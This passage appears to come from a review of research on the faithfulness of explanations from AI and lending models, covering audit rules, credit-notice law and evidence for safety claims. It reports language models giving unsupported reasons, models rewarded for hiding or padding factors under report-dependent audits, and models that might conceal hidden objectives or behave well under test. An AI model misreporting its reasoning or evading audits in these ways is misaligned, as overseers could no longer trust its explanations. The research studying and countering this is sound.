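Arcuschin and colleagues also found unsupported steps in correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example and then said that a "careful examination" had ruled out all the other cases, but its solution contained no such examination. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a good one. Even a chain of thought without visible flaws may leave out something that mattered to the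 answer.

The reasons a model states can have the same problem when the request is more open-ended. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and explained in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. The show's fame may still have played some part, and putting an obscure show first would help show how much.

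### Predicting answers to related questions

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets and asked, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. The test had four steps:

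1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related question from the same dataset. In most of the datasets, it differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. Five other language models predict the answer to the related question, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the model's real answer.

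They score the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they achieve:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of the 30 possible points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Perfect prediction isn't possible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain given this randomness was 77.8%, and the measured gain was 35.6%.

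The explanations therefore contained useful information, but most of it wasn't specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the other model's. In the other four families, the two gains differed by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Much of the benefit may come from reading any sensible argument for the answer.

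Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors, after reading it, wrongly predict the model's answer to a related question. Among the models with published figures, the rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. One example came from GPT-5.2, whose rate was 7.7%. In a traffic dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

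The gain also depends on the task. It averaged 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviour by two Qwen models in mostly real user conversations. The models' own explanations didn't help predictors judge whether a particular edit to the user's prompt would change the behaviour. They suggest that this result may differ from the earlier one because tidy tables of features are unlike open-ended requests. Audits often begin with unexpected behaviour, so this negative result is probably the better guide for them.

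Training the models to explain such behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. (In the earlier tests with planted rules, too, false reasons were worse than none.)

### Why a good average can hide the factor that matters

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their gain describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. In an invented example of how much the two can differ, a lender's model explains a refusal by citing the applicant's income and debts, which do matter, but omits the postcode. An auditor has 1,000 related applications, only 50 of which have a different postcode from the original.

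| Related applications | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 950 | 70% | 80% |
| Different postcode | 50 | 70% | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 77% |

The overall gain is 7/30, or 23%, which is well within the published range. But for the 50 applications that could reveal discrimination by postcode, the explanation makes predictions much worse. If none of the related applications had a different postcode, the table would show only the improvement.

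The same is true of any influence that the test holds constant. Mayne and colleagues turned most of their data into questions with fixed templates, so their main results can't show an effect of wording or of the order of the facts. In the television show example, list position was the main cause, and a test that kept the list in the same order would have missed it.

An auditor who suspects a factor should therefore write related questions that change only that factor, then calculate the gain for those questions separately. Mayne and colleagues similarly compared how often explanations were highly misleading with and without a change in each feature. For predictions of breast cancer recurrence, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the change included whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the tumour's degree of malignancy, the feature that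 most influenced the models' answers, made almost no difference.

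## Checking the factors an explanation does not mention

To find an omitted influence, such as the postcode in the lender example, an auditor has to test factors that the explanation doesn't mention. Each test takes several runs of the model, so nobody can test every factor. An auditor who saves runs by testing only the factors described as important in the explanation will miss any influence it omits.

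In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues work out how this affects a model that is scored on its explanations. The auditor first announces the scoring method and the rule for choosing which factors to check. The model then answers a question and rates the importance of each factor in the question, such as a paragraph or a person's age, from 0 to 1.

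### Scoring a report

A factor's influence, Δ, is the chance that replacing it changes the model's answer. The auditor can't try every possible replacement, so they try *n* of them and estimate Δ as the share that changed the answer. This estimate is right on average, but its variance across sets of replacements is Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*.

For each factor the auditor checks, the model loses the square of the difference between the reported number, *p*, and the estimate. On average, a check costs

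(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*

The first term is the error in the report, which is zero if the report is true. The second is the noise in the auditor's estimate, which lowers the model's score however accurate the report is. If the auditor chooses factors without regard to the report, the model can't reduce the penalty from noise, so a true report gets the best score. If the choice depends on the report, the model can avoid that penalty by reporting whatever keeps the auditor from checking.

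### Silence and padding

Suppose a question has five factors, each with an influence of 0.5, and the auditor can run at most two checks with three replacements each. Noise adds a penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083, per check. The table gives the model's average score.

| How the auditor chooses the two checks | Model reports 0.5 for every factor | Model reports 0 for every factor |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | −0.17 | 0 |
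| Equal chance for every factor | −0.17 | −0.67 |

If the report determines which factors are checked, a report of all zeros is never checked, so it scores better than a truthful one. If every factor is equally likely to be checked, each check of a false zero adds a penalty of 0.25 for the error and 0.083 for the noise.

A sensible auditor would be suspicious of an explanation in which nothing mattered, and would check some factors anyway. In this example, that would be enough, because any report that gets two checks loses at least 0.17. But this suspicion doesn't help when some factors are noisier than others. Suppose the first factor has an influence of 1, so that replacing it always changes the answer, and the other four still have an influence of 0.5. If the model reports 1 for the first factor and 0 for the rest, all the checks go to the first factor and confirm the report exactly, so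 the model loses nothing. A truthful report would lose 0.11. If the reader sees only the factors reported above zero, everything in the explanation that loses less is true, but it omits four of the five influences.

If the auditor tries to discourage omissions by giving a bonus for each reported factor they check, the bonus rewards padding. With a bonus of *B*, reporting an influence of *p* for a factor that has none earns *B* − *p*² per check, which is positive whenever *p* is between 0 and √*B*. If the bonus is 0.25, reporting a useless factor at 0.2 earns 0.21 per check. Truthfully reporting a factor with an influence of 0.5 earns only 0.17, because the estimate of its influence is noisy, while the estimate for the useless factor is not.

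### A minimum rate of checks

Zhang and colleagues propose reserving part of the budget, which they call a floor, for checking factors chosen at random, each equally likely to be picked regardless of the report. They recommend a floor of 10%. The report can still guide the remaining checks.

In the first five-factor example, 10% is too little. Silence would lose 0.067 and the truth 0.17, so silence would still pay. The floor has to exceed 25% before the truth does better. When all factors have the same influence, the formula in the paper's proof simplifies to

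minimum floor = (1 − Δ) / (*n*Δ + 1 − Δ)

With three replacements per check, the minimum is about 4% for an influence of 0.9 but 75% for an influence of 0.1, so weak influences are the hardest to get a model to report. Using more replacements lowers the minimum. With ten per check, it falls to 9% for an influence of 0.5.

A floor of 10% worked well in the paper's experiments, probably because most factors either always changed the answer or never did. In all four cases the paper describes in detail, every estimated influence is 0 or 1, so there is no noise to avoid and any floor is enough.

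The proof compares truthful reporting only with leaving factors out entirely. In the example with unequal influences, a floor of 30% removes the gain from naming only the first factor. But a model that reported 0.48 instead of 0.5 for the other four would still lose about 0.0005 points less than a truthful one. The inaccuracy is trivial, but it means that a truthful report is guaranteed to be the best one only when none of the checks depend on the report.

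A small floor also deters omissions better than it reveals them. With two checks, five factors and a floor of 10%, an omitted factor has a 4% chance of being checked in any one explanation. If the model omits the same factor from 100 explanations, the chance that it is checked at least once is 98%. An auditor who needs to know about a single decision should either run more checks or give every factor an equal chance of being checked, which raises the omitted factor's chance to 40%.

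### Whether language models hide factors

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 on 200 questions from each of four datasets. They first asked the models for honest reports, with no reward, and checked every factor. The scores in the table are 1 minus the average squared error, so 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Factors | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics problems in words | Numbers in the problem | 0.965 |
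| HotpotQA, questions about ten paragraphs | Paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ, questions that test for social bias | Identity, behaviour, context, qualifications, wording | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions with evidence | Facts | 0.458 |

These scores look better than they are. Reporting 0.5 for every factor would always score at least 0.75, because the error could never exceed 0.5. All five models scored below 0.75 on BBQ, and four scored far below it on StrategyQA.

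In one BBQ question, Helen and John both face hard mathematics questions in a job interview. Helen does badly, John does well, and the question is who is good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John". Its answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' gender, their qualifications or the wording of the question, but its report gave gender and qualifications no importance at all. It gave most of the importance to behaviour and context, which had no effect. Checks that followed this report would never have reached gender. (The result doesn't prove that the model was biased. If the alteration also exchanged the two names, an unbiased model would have changed its answer too.)

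The researchers then used the influences they had measured to calculate what a program would report if it only maximized its score. When checks followed the report, it falsely reported 36.9% of factors as zero and reported the other 63.1% truthfully. With a bonus, it exaggerated 63.1% of factors. The matching figures suggest that those factors had no influence, and that without the bonus the program reported zero for nearly every factor that did. When checks were independent of the report, it reported every factor truthfully, and with a floor of 10% it reported about 98% truthfully. Two other scoring formulas gave similar results, so the problem comes from how the checks are chosen and not from the squared error.

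Real models behaved this way mainly when the researchers spelled out the payoffs. The researchers gave each model a menu of reports, including the truth and all zeros, and told it to earn as much as possible. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose all zeros if checks followed the report and the truth if they didn't. But the prompt also told them to choose the option with the highest reward shown, so this result shows little more than that they can find the largest number in a list. When the models had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted to it much less.

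In a further test, the models played repeated rounds and saw their running score. They hid more factors when checks followed the report, and the effect was clearer in the two strongest models over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction.

There is therefore little evidence that today's models work out that they can benefit from leaving a factor out of an explanation. Training could teach them to omit factors without any such reasoning, if developers rewarded explanations using checks that covered only the factors mentioned, but none of the experiments involved training. The argument for independent checks doesn't depend on strategic behaviour. The model in the Helen and John case had no incentive to omit gender, but an auditor who checked only the factors it named would still have missed gender's influence.

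### The list of factors

As with any removal test, the auditor can check only the factors on their list. The result also depends on how the list divides up the input. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five BBQ factors into two broad groups, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794, although the models' reports were the same. If gender and qualifications are combined into one factor called "details of the candidates", an explanation can cite that factor truthfully without showing which of the two mattered. The auditor, rather than the company under audit, should therefore draw up the list.

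The method also replaces one factor at a time, so it misses backup and joint evidence. Even a factor that works alone is easy to miss if its influence is weak. With an influence of 0.1, three replacements will all leave the answer unchanged 73% of the time. The estimates varied noticeably with the kind of replacement.

### Explanations designed to disclose little

A company may have its own reasons for giving uninformative explanations. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, present FaithfulDefense, a method for companies whose models consist of readable rules. Such a model refuses a loan if the applicant meets every condition of at least one rule. FaithfulDefense produces the explanation as follows:

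1. If an explanation given to an earlier applicant also fits this one, use it again.
2. Otherwise, take a rule that the applicant meets, such as "income below 5,000".
3. Add other conditions that are true of the applicant, such as "aged 20 or under", up to a fixed number. Choose the ones that make the whole description fit as few people in the data as possible.

Everyone aged 20 or under with an income below 5,000 is refused, so the explanation is true of the model. To confirm this, the researchers used the explanations to predict refusals in three credit datasets. The false positive rate, the share of accepted applicants whom the explanations marked as refused, was 0 in all three, compared with 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% for LIME. The zeros follow from the design, since adding conditions to a rule can only shrink the group it describes. Adding random conditions also gave a rate of 0.

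The purpose of disclosing so little is to make the model harder for competitors to copy. A competitor can submit many invented applications and train a copy of the model on the answers, and informative explanations make this faster. Zhong, Chen and Rudin worry that companies unable to protect a readable model will keep using unreadable ones with unfaithful explanations. On the two larger datasets, copying the model generally took more queries with FaithfulDefense than when the company quoted the rule. In some tests, FaithfulDefense's explanations helped the copier hardly more than no explanation at all, which indicates that an honest applicant would also learn little from them.

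An explanation of this kind can score perfectly on both basic tests of coverage. Suppose it cites income and age, but low income is the only reason for the refusal. Keeping both factors fixed preserves the refusal, and changing both reverses it. Changing age alone is the only way to reveal that it had no effect. Zhong, Chen and Rudin defend the added age condition by noting that the company could split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then quote a complete rule. Their point is correct, but an applicant who concludes that age counted against them will still be wrong.

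The explanation can also omit a reason. If the model has a separate rule against lending to unemployed people, a higher income won't get an unemployed applicant the loan. The researchers would attach a notice saying that there may be other reasons. A company that wanted to hide a rule about postcodes could quote another rule whenever one also applied to the applicant.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still reveal nothing beyond the prediction itself. Zhong, Chen and Rudin mention an extreme case in which a lender tells an applicant that everyone with exactly the same credit history was also refused.

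### Choosing among true explanations

Most companies would not need a special method, because ordinary methods already offer a wide choice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warned that a short explanation has to leave things out, and that whoever decides what to leave out gains new power over the applicant.

Lenders have an especially wide choice of counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compared several algorithms on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A lender could therefore include any feature it liked by switching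 algorithms. Some algorithms also give different results each time they run, so a lender could rerun one until it gave a convenient explanation. Goethals and colleagues suggest several motives, including avoiding liability and increasing profit.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the one that ranks first under the provider's real criterion. In the paper's invented example, a lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features. The table includes two of the five available explanations.

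| | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
| Explanation A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Explanation B | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The lender should give explanation A, but A would reveal that gender matters. It can give B instead and tell the auditor that it ranks explanations by distance, a standard measure that combines the sizes of all the changes. B ranks first by that measure, so the auditor sees nothing wrong.

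Hinns and colleagues find that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often can't detect cherry-picking, because legitimate choices change the explanations more than dishonest selection does. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible, instead of relying on detection. An auditor who suspects gender can also ignore both explanations and submit the application twice with an income of €28,000, once as a man and once as a woman.

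### When the auditor and the company want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that auditors should generally work this way. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused applicant contesting the decision. Having several possible explanations is useful in a cooperative setting, where everyone wants the most informative one, but in an adversarial setting it lets the company choose the one that is hardest to challenge. For a dataset of German loan applicants, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. The company also chooses the model, and two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could receive quite different attributions.

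They advise examiners to ignore the company's explanations, because even a basic check of an explanation requires permission to query the model, and with that permission an examiner can look for discrimination directly. This goes slightly too far, because an explanation is also a statement that an examiner can hold the company to, and a false one is worth knowing about. But the explanation shouldn't determine which factors the examiner tests.

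Bordt and colleagues expected models with readable rules to be less open to manipulation, although they knew of no research on the question. FaithfulDefense suggests they were only partly right. Readable rules can guarantee that an explanation is true, but the company still decides how much to disclose.

Applicants and campaign groups usually can't query the model, but they can pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study how many cases such a group would need in order to check whether the explanations match the decisions. In the worst case, the number grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each explanation applies to. If an explanation applies to one applicant in 10,000, the group will find only about one relevant case in every 10,000 it collects. FaithfulDefense makes this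 share as small as it can to protect the company's model, which also makes the explanations harder for outsiders to check. An auditor who can submit invented applications avoids this problem by creating relevant cases. Explanations that match the decisions can still mislead in other ways.

Cryptography can prevent some of the tricks. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank commits to one model in advance without revealing it. With each explanation, the bank supplies a mathematical proof that it applied the agreed version of LIME to that model. The bank and the customer both contribute to the random numbers in the calculation, which should stop the bank from rerunning it until it likes the result. For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. But the proof shows only that the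 bank computed the explanation correctly. This version of LIME reports a fixed number of features, so a correctly computed explanation can still omit the postcode if it ranked just below the last feature reported.

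## What oversight claims can rest on

A bank can prove that it computed an explanation correctly without showing that the postcode did not affect the decision. Whether that matters depends on what someone wants to conclude about the model, since some conclusions need an explanation that covers far more of the decision than others do.

### Three kinds of claim

The claim "the model used X" needs only a faithful explanation. When DeGrave's team swapped the side markers on chest X-rays, the result showed that the classifier used the markers. It would have shown this even if the markers had been only one of fifty influences.

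The claim that X was the main reason for an output requires comparing X with everything else that contributed. The marker swap can't show that the markers outweighed the lungs, because the team didn't swap the lungs. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, though. If X accounts for 45% of a score and everything outside the explanation accounts for 40%, nothing outside it can have contributed more than X, provided that the contributions simply add up and none is negative.

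The claim that a model did not use Y needs a direct test of Y. Suppose a lender's explanation cites income and debts, and the lender says its model ignores postcodes. An auditor can resubmit 300 applications with only the postcode changed. If no decision changes, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) gives 95% confidence that changing the postcode alone would change fewer than about 1% of decisions like these. This is a weaker claim than "did not use", but the evidence can support it. Comparing scores instead of decisions makes the test more sensitive. The auditor should also change the postcode together with other factors, in case one of them can substitute for it and hide its effect.

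### When silence counts as evidence

An explanation that doesn't mention the postcode is evidence about the postcode only if the method would probably have mentioned it. Let *r* be the chance that the method reports Y when the model uses Y, and *f* the chance that it reports Y when the model doesn't. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that the model uses Y by

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose the auditor starts with even odds. If Y is missing from a method's concept bank, *r* and *f* are both 0, so the probability stays at 50%. If a random check has a 4% chance of reaching an omitted factor and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 49%. With *r* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, it falls to about 5%.

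Measuring *r* requires models known to use Y, which is a good reason to plant signals. In the watermark experiment with cats and dogs, heat maps gave the watermark about the same importance whether or not the classifier had learned to rely on it. When *r* and *f* are that close, whether an explanation mentions Y is little evidence of whether the model uses it.

The same check applies to descriptions of a model's internals. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may appear to represent a concept but fail to activate in some cases of it, because another feature has absorbed them. They advise checking the feature's recall, the share of real cases in which it activates, which is the same quantity as *r*. If a "deception" feature activates for 60% of deceptive answers and no honest ones, its activation is strong evidence of deception, but if the feature doesn't activate, a 50% probability of deception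 falls only to 29%.

### What US law requires when a lender refuses credit

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires them to state the "principal reasons". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*, which treats the three questions about an explanation differently:

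- **Faithfulness.** The law requires it. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored".
- **Coverage.** The law requires some. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- **A proper ground for the decision.** The notice doesn't have to offer one. If the age of the applicant's car was an actual reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

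A notice may also omit the direction of an effect. "Length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence", so the notice would read the same if a faulty model penalised people for staying too long at one address.

The interpretation doesn't set a number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Four is few for a large model. According to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, CFPB examiners found that car-loan lenders were using scoring models with more than a thousand inputs and had not validated their processes for selecting reasons. Nobody knows *r* in such a case, and an applicant can't assume that a factor missing from the list was unimportant.

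Nor does the interpretation prescribe a method. It offers two examples, and each compares the applicant's points on every factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, the other the average for all applicants. These can disagree, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
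|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 32 | 17 |

The history ranks first under one method and the payment record under the other. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on another, in which case there are no separate points to compare.

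### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose reasons in such cases, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as "credit history".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using Shapley values. To get a factor's share, switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's one at a time, record how much the score moves when this factor switches, and average over every possible order.
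4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log odds that the applicant will default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way is equivalent to maximising a particular measure of faithfulness. The measure replaces many sets of factors with their reference values, then correlates the resulting fall in the score with the share of the notice's reasons that were in each set. An auditor who used this measure to compare notices of the same length would always rate the procedure's own choice highest, just as FaithTrace always ranks first on slopes. The measure therefore needs outside justification, which Shanklin and colleagues look for in the notice's purpose.

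There are good grounds for settling one choice, the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference just inside the approval line. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. With that reference, the notice could cite income as a reason for refusal even when it was high enough for approval.

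### Two factors that matter only together

Joint effects are harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments independently raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, so all four factors together raise them by 9.5.

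The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to the short history and the high utilisation. The history adds nothing in the half of the orders where it switches before the utilisation, and 4 in the half where it switches afterwards. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries, whose shares are 3 and 2.5. But correcting the utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

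The reply in favour of Shapley values is that sharing a joint effect avoids counting it twice. Taking the example a little further shows that this is a serious point:

| Reasons in the notice | Largest fall from correcting one | Fall from correcting both |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries (largest Shapley shares) | 3 | 5.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation (largest single corrections) | 4 | 4 |
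| Late payments, high utilisation | 4 | 7 |

If the lender ranked factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, it would name the short history and the high utilisation. The applicant might expect a fall of 8 from correcting both, but would get only 4, less than from correcting the Shapley pair. Neither ranking selects the most useful pair, which is in the last row.

Which notice helps most also depends on how far the applicant is from approval. If the score is 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting the utilisation is enough, but correcting only the late payments or only the inquiries is not. If the score is 6 above, the applicant needs a pair like the one in the last row.

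Ranking factors by single corrections fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting one leaves the penalty in place and both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose that lenders use this ranking instead of Shapley shares. They conclude that anyone who uses Shapley shares has to explain why dividing up responsibility should decide what lenders tell the applicant. The argument from double counting is also weaker for a notice than for a full attribution, because a notice lists reasons without numbers and the applicant never sees a total that could be wrong.

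A lender could instead compare sets of reasons by correcting every reason in a set and measuring how far the score falls. With 20 factors there are 4,845 possible sets of four, which a computer can easily test. This method handles both kinds of joint effect, but two sets can tie. In the example, correcting late payments and short history together would also lower the score by 7, and choosing that pair would again hide an error in the utilisation figure. The simplest solution here is to name all four factors. The official interpretation allows this, so an auditor should ask a lender that names only two why it left out the others.

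### The legal position in 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders still owe applicants accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

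A final rule published on April 22, 2026 changed Regulation B in other ways. According to the law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Under the effects test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the changes took effect on July 21. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, have sued to overturn the changes but did not ask the court to suspend them in the meantime. Written arguments are scheduled to continue until January 12, 2027.

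The rule keeps the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex. More therefore depends on whether the model used such a characteristic, and a list of principal reasons can't establish that. Suppose a lender denies a woman credit because her risk score is 0.3 above the cut-off. Late payments added 3 to her score, inquiries added 2.5, and her sex added 0.5. A notice giving the two largest reasons would omit her sex, although the lender would have approved an otherwise identical man. An auditor would find this by resubmitting her application with only the sex changed.

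Colorado has taken a different approach to errors in the data. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks there must show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The applicant with the wrong utilisation figure would at least see it. But someone who receives a thousand correct values still won't know which ones led to the refusal, so the list works best alongside the notice of principal reasons.

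### "Main elements" in European law

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

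Article 86 requires an explanation to cover the "main elements" of a decision. This is a looser requirement than "principal reasons", because the article doesn't say that no main element may be left out and gives no example of how to select them. But it also requires the explanation to cover the AI system's role in the whole procedure. If a bank employee overrules a favourable score, the explanation should therefore say so, which an attribution of the score alone would not reveal.

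Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, this right applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those for classifying systems as high-risk, until as late as December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that classification, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check the Act's latest amendments.

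Another part of the Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a high-risk system's output. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object that this requirement sets no standard of fidelity and no method of verification. They argue that a heat map would be enough on a permissive reading.

### Safety claims about advanced models

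Their main subject is a harder kind of claim. Governments increasingly want evidence that an advanced model lacks some dangerous property altogether, such as a hidden objective, a goal that it pursues without revealing it. In their position paper, from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu review 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments. They argue that testing a model's behaviour is good evidence for some claims but can't support others:

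| Claim | Is behavioural testing enough? | Do auditors need evidence from inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within stated limits | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The argument is that a model that conceals an objective during tests produces the same test record as a model with no such objective. Rare behaviour is difficult to catch even without concealment. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, a tester needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the model recognises the test and behaves well, the rate at which test prompts trigger the behaviour, *r*, is close to 0 however many prompts the tester uses.

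Seth and Sankarapu cite California, where the law kept safety claims but not the proposed outside checks on them. A 2024 bill, SB-1047, would have required outside parties to make safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. Its 2025 replacement, SB-53, still covers catastrophic risks but relies on disclosure and incident reports.

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that developers can combine good tests into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, as is done in aviation and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for limits on bias or errors, but they answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet, while nothing comparable yet exists for advanced AI. Their answer seems right for a model that might behave differently under test. It is less convincing for a weaker model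 that can't tell a test from real use, if someone can establish that it can't.

"Yes" in the last column of the table doesn't mean that internal evidence is sufficient. Seth and Sankarapu say themselves that the methods are not mature enough to close the gap. They cite three results in their favour:

- In a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data.
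- Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.
- Probes on reasoning models found that the internal signs of an intention to refuse can drop sharply just before the answer begins, which nobody could see from the output.

The hidden-objective exercise and the drop in refusal both show that something is present in a model. Such claims need little coverage, because an auditor who finds one hidden objective has proved that it exists, whatever else the model contains. A team that searched and found nothing would need to know how often such a search succeeds before concluding that nothing is there.

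The probe result includes such a figure, because its detection rate estimates *r*. But that rate measures coverage of deceptive responses in the test scenarios, not of the model's computation, and another model may deceive in ways the probe has not been exposed to. Rare deception is a problem even at the reported rates. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them will miss five and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The probe would be a useful monitor, but a day without alarms would not show that the model never deceives.

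Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a pilot scheme in which a developer supports a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, using three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A probe predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt calls for a refusal.
2. An experiment identifies components whose removal makes refusals drop below a set threshold.
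3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that this mechanism emerged during that training.

An independent verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment, with a limited computing budget and minimum standards fixed in advance, such as an AUC of at least 0.95 for the probe. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence fails. Seth and Sankarapu think that the probes and smaller experiments are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible on the largest models.

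The scheme would make internal evidence much easier to check. But its claims take the form "the model reliably does this in that context", while the paper was motivated by claims about hidden objectives. All three kinds of evidence could hold for one refusal mechanism while an unusual prompt activates a different route that leads the model to help. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one weak assurance with another. They answer that agreement between three kinds of evidence is harder to achieve by accident or by gaming. That is true, but such agreement mostly strengthens the case that the known mechanism is real, and does much less to rule out a second one. They sensibly propose that governments ask developers for narrower claims if the pilot fails.

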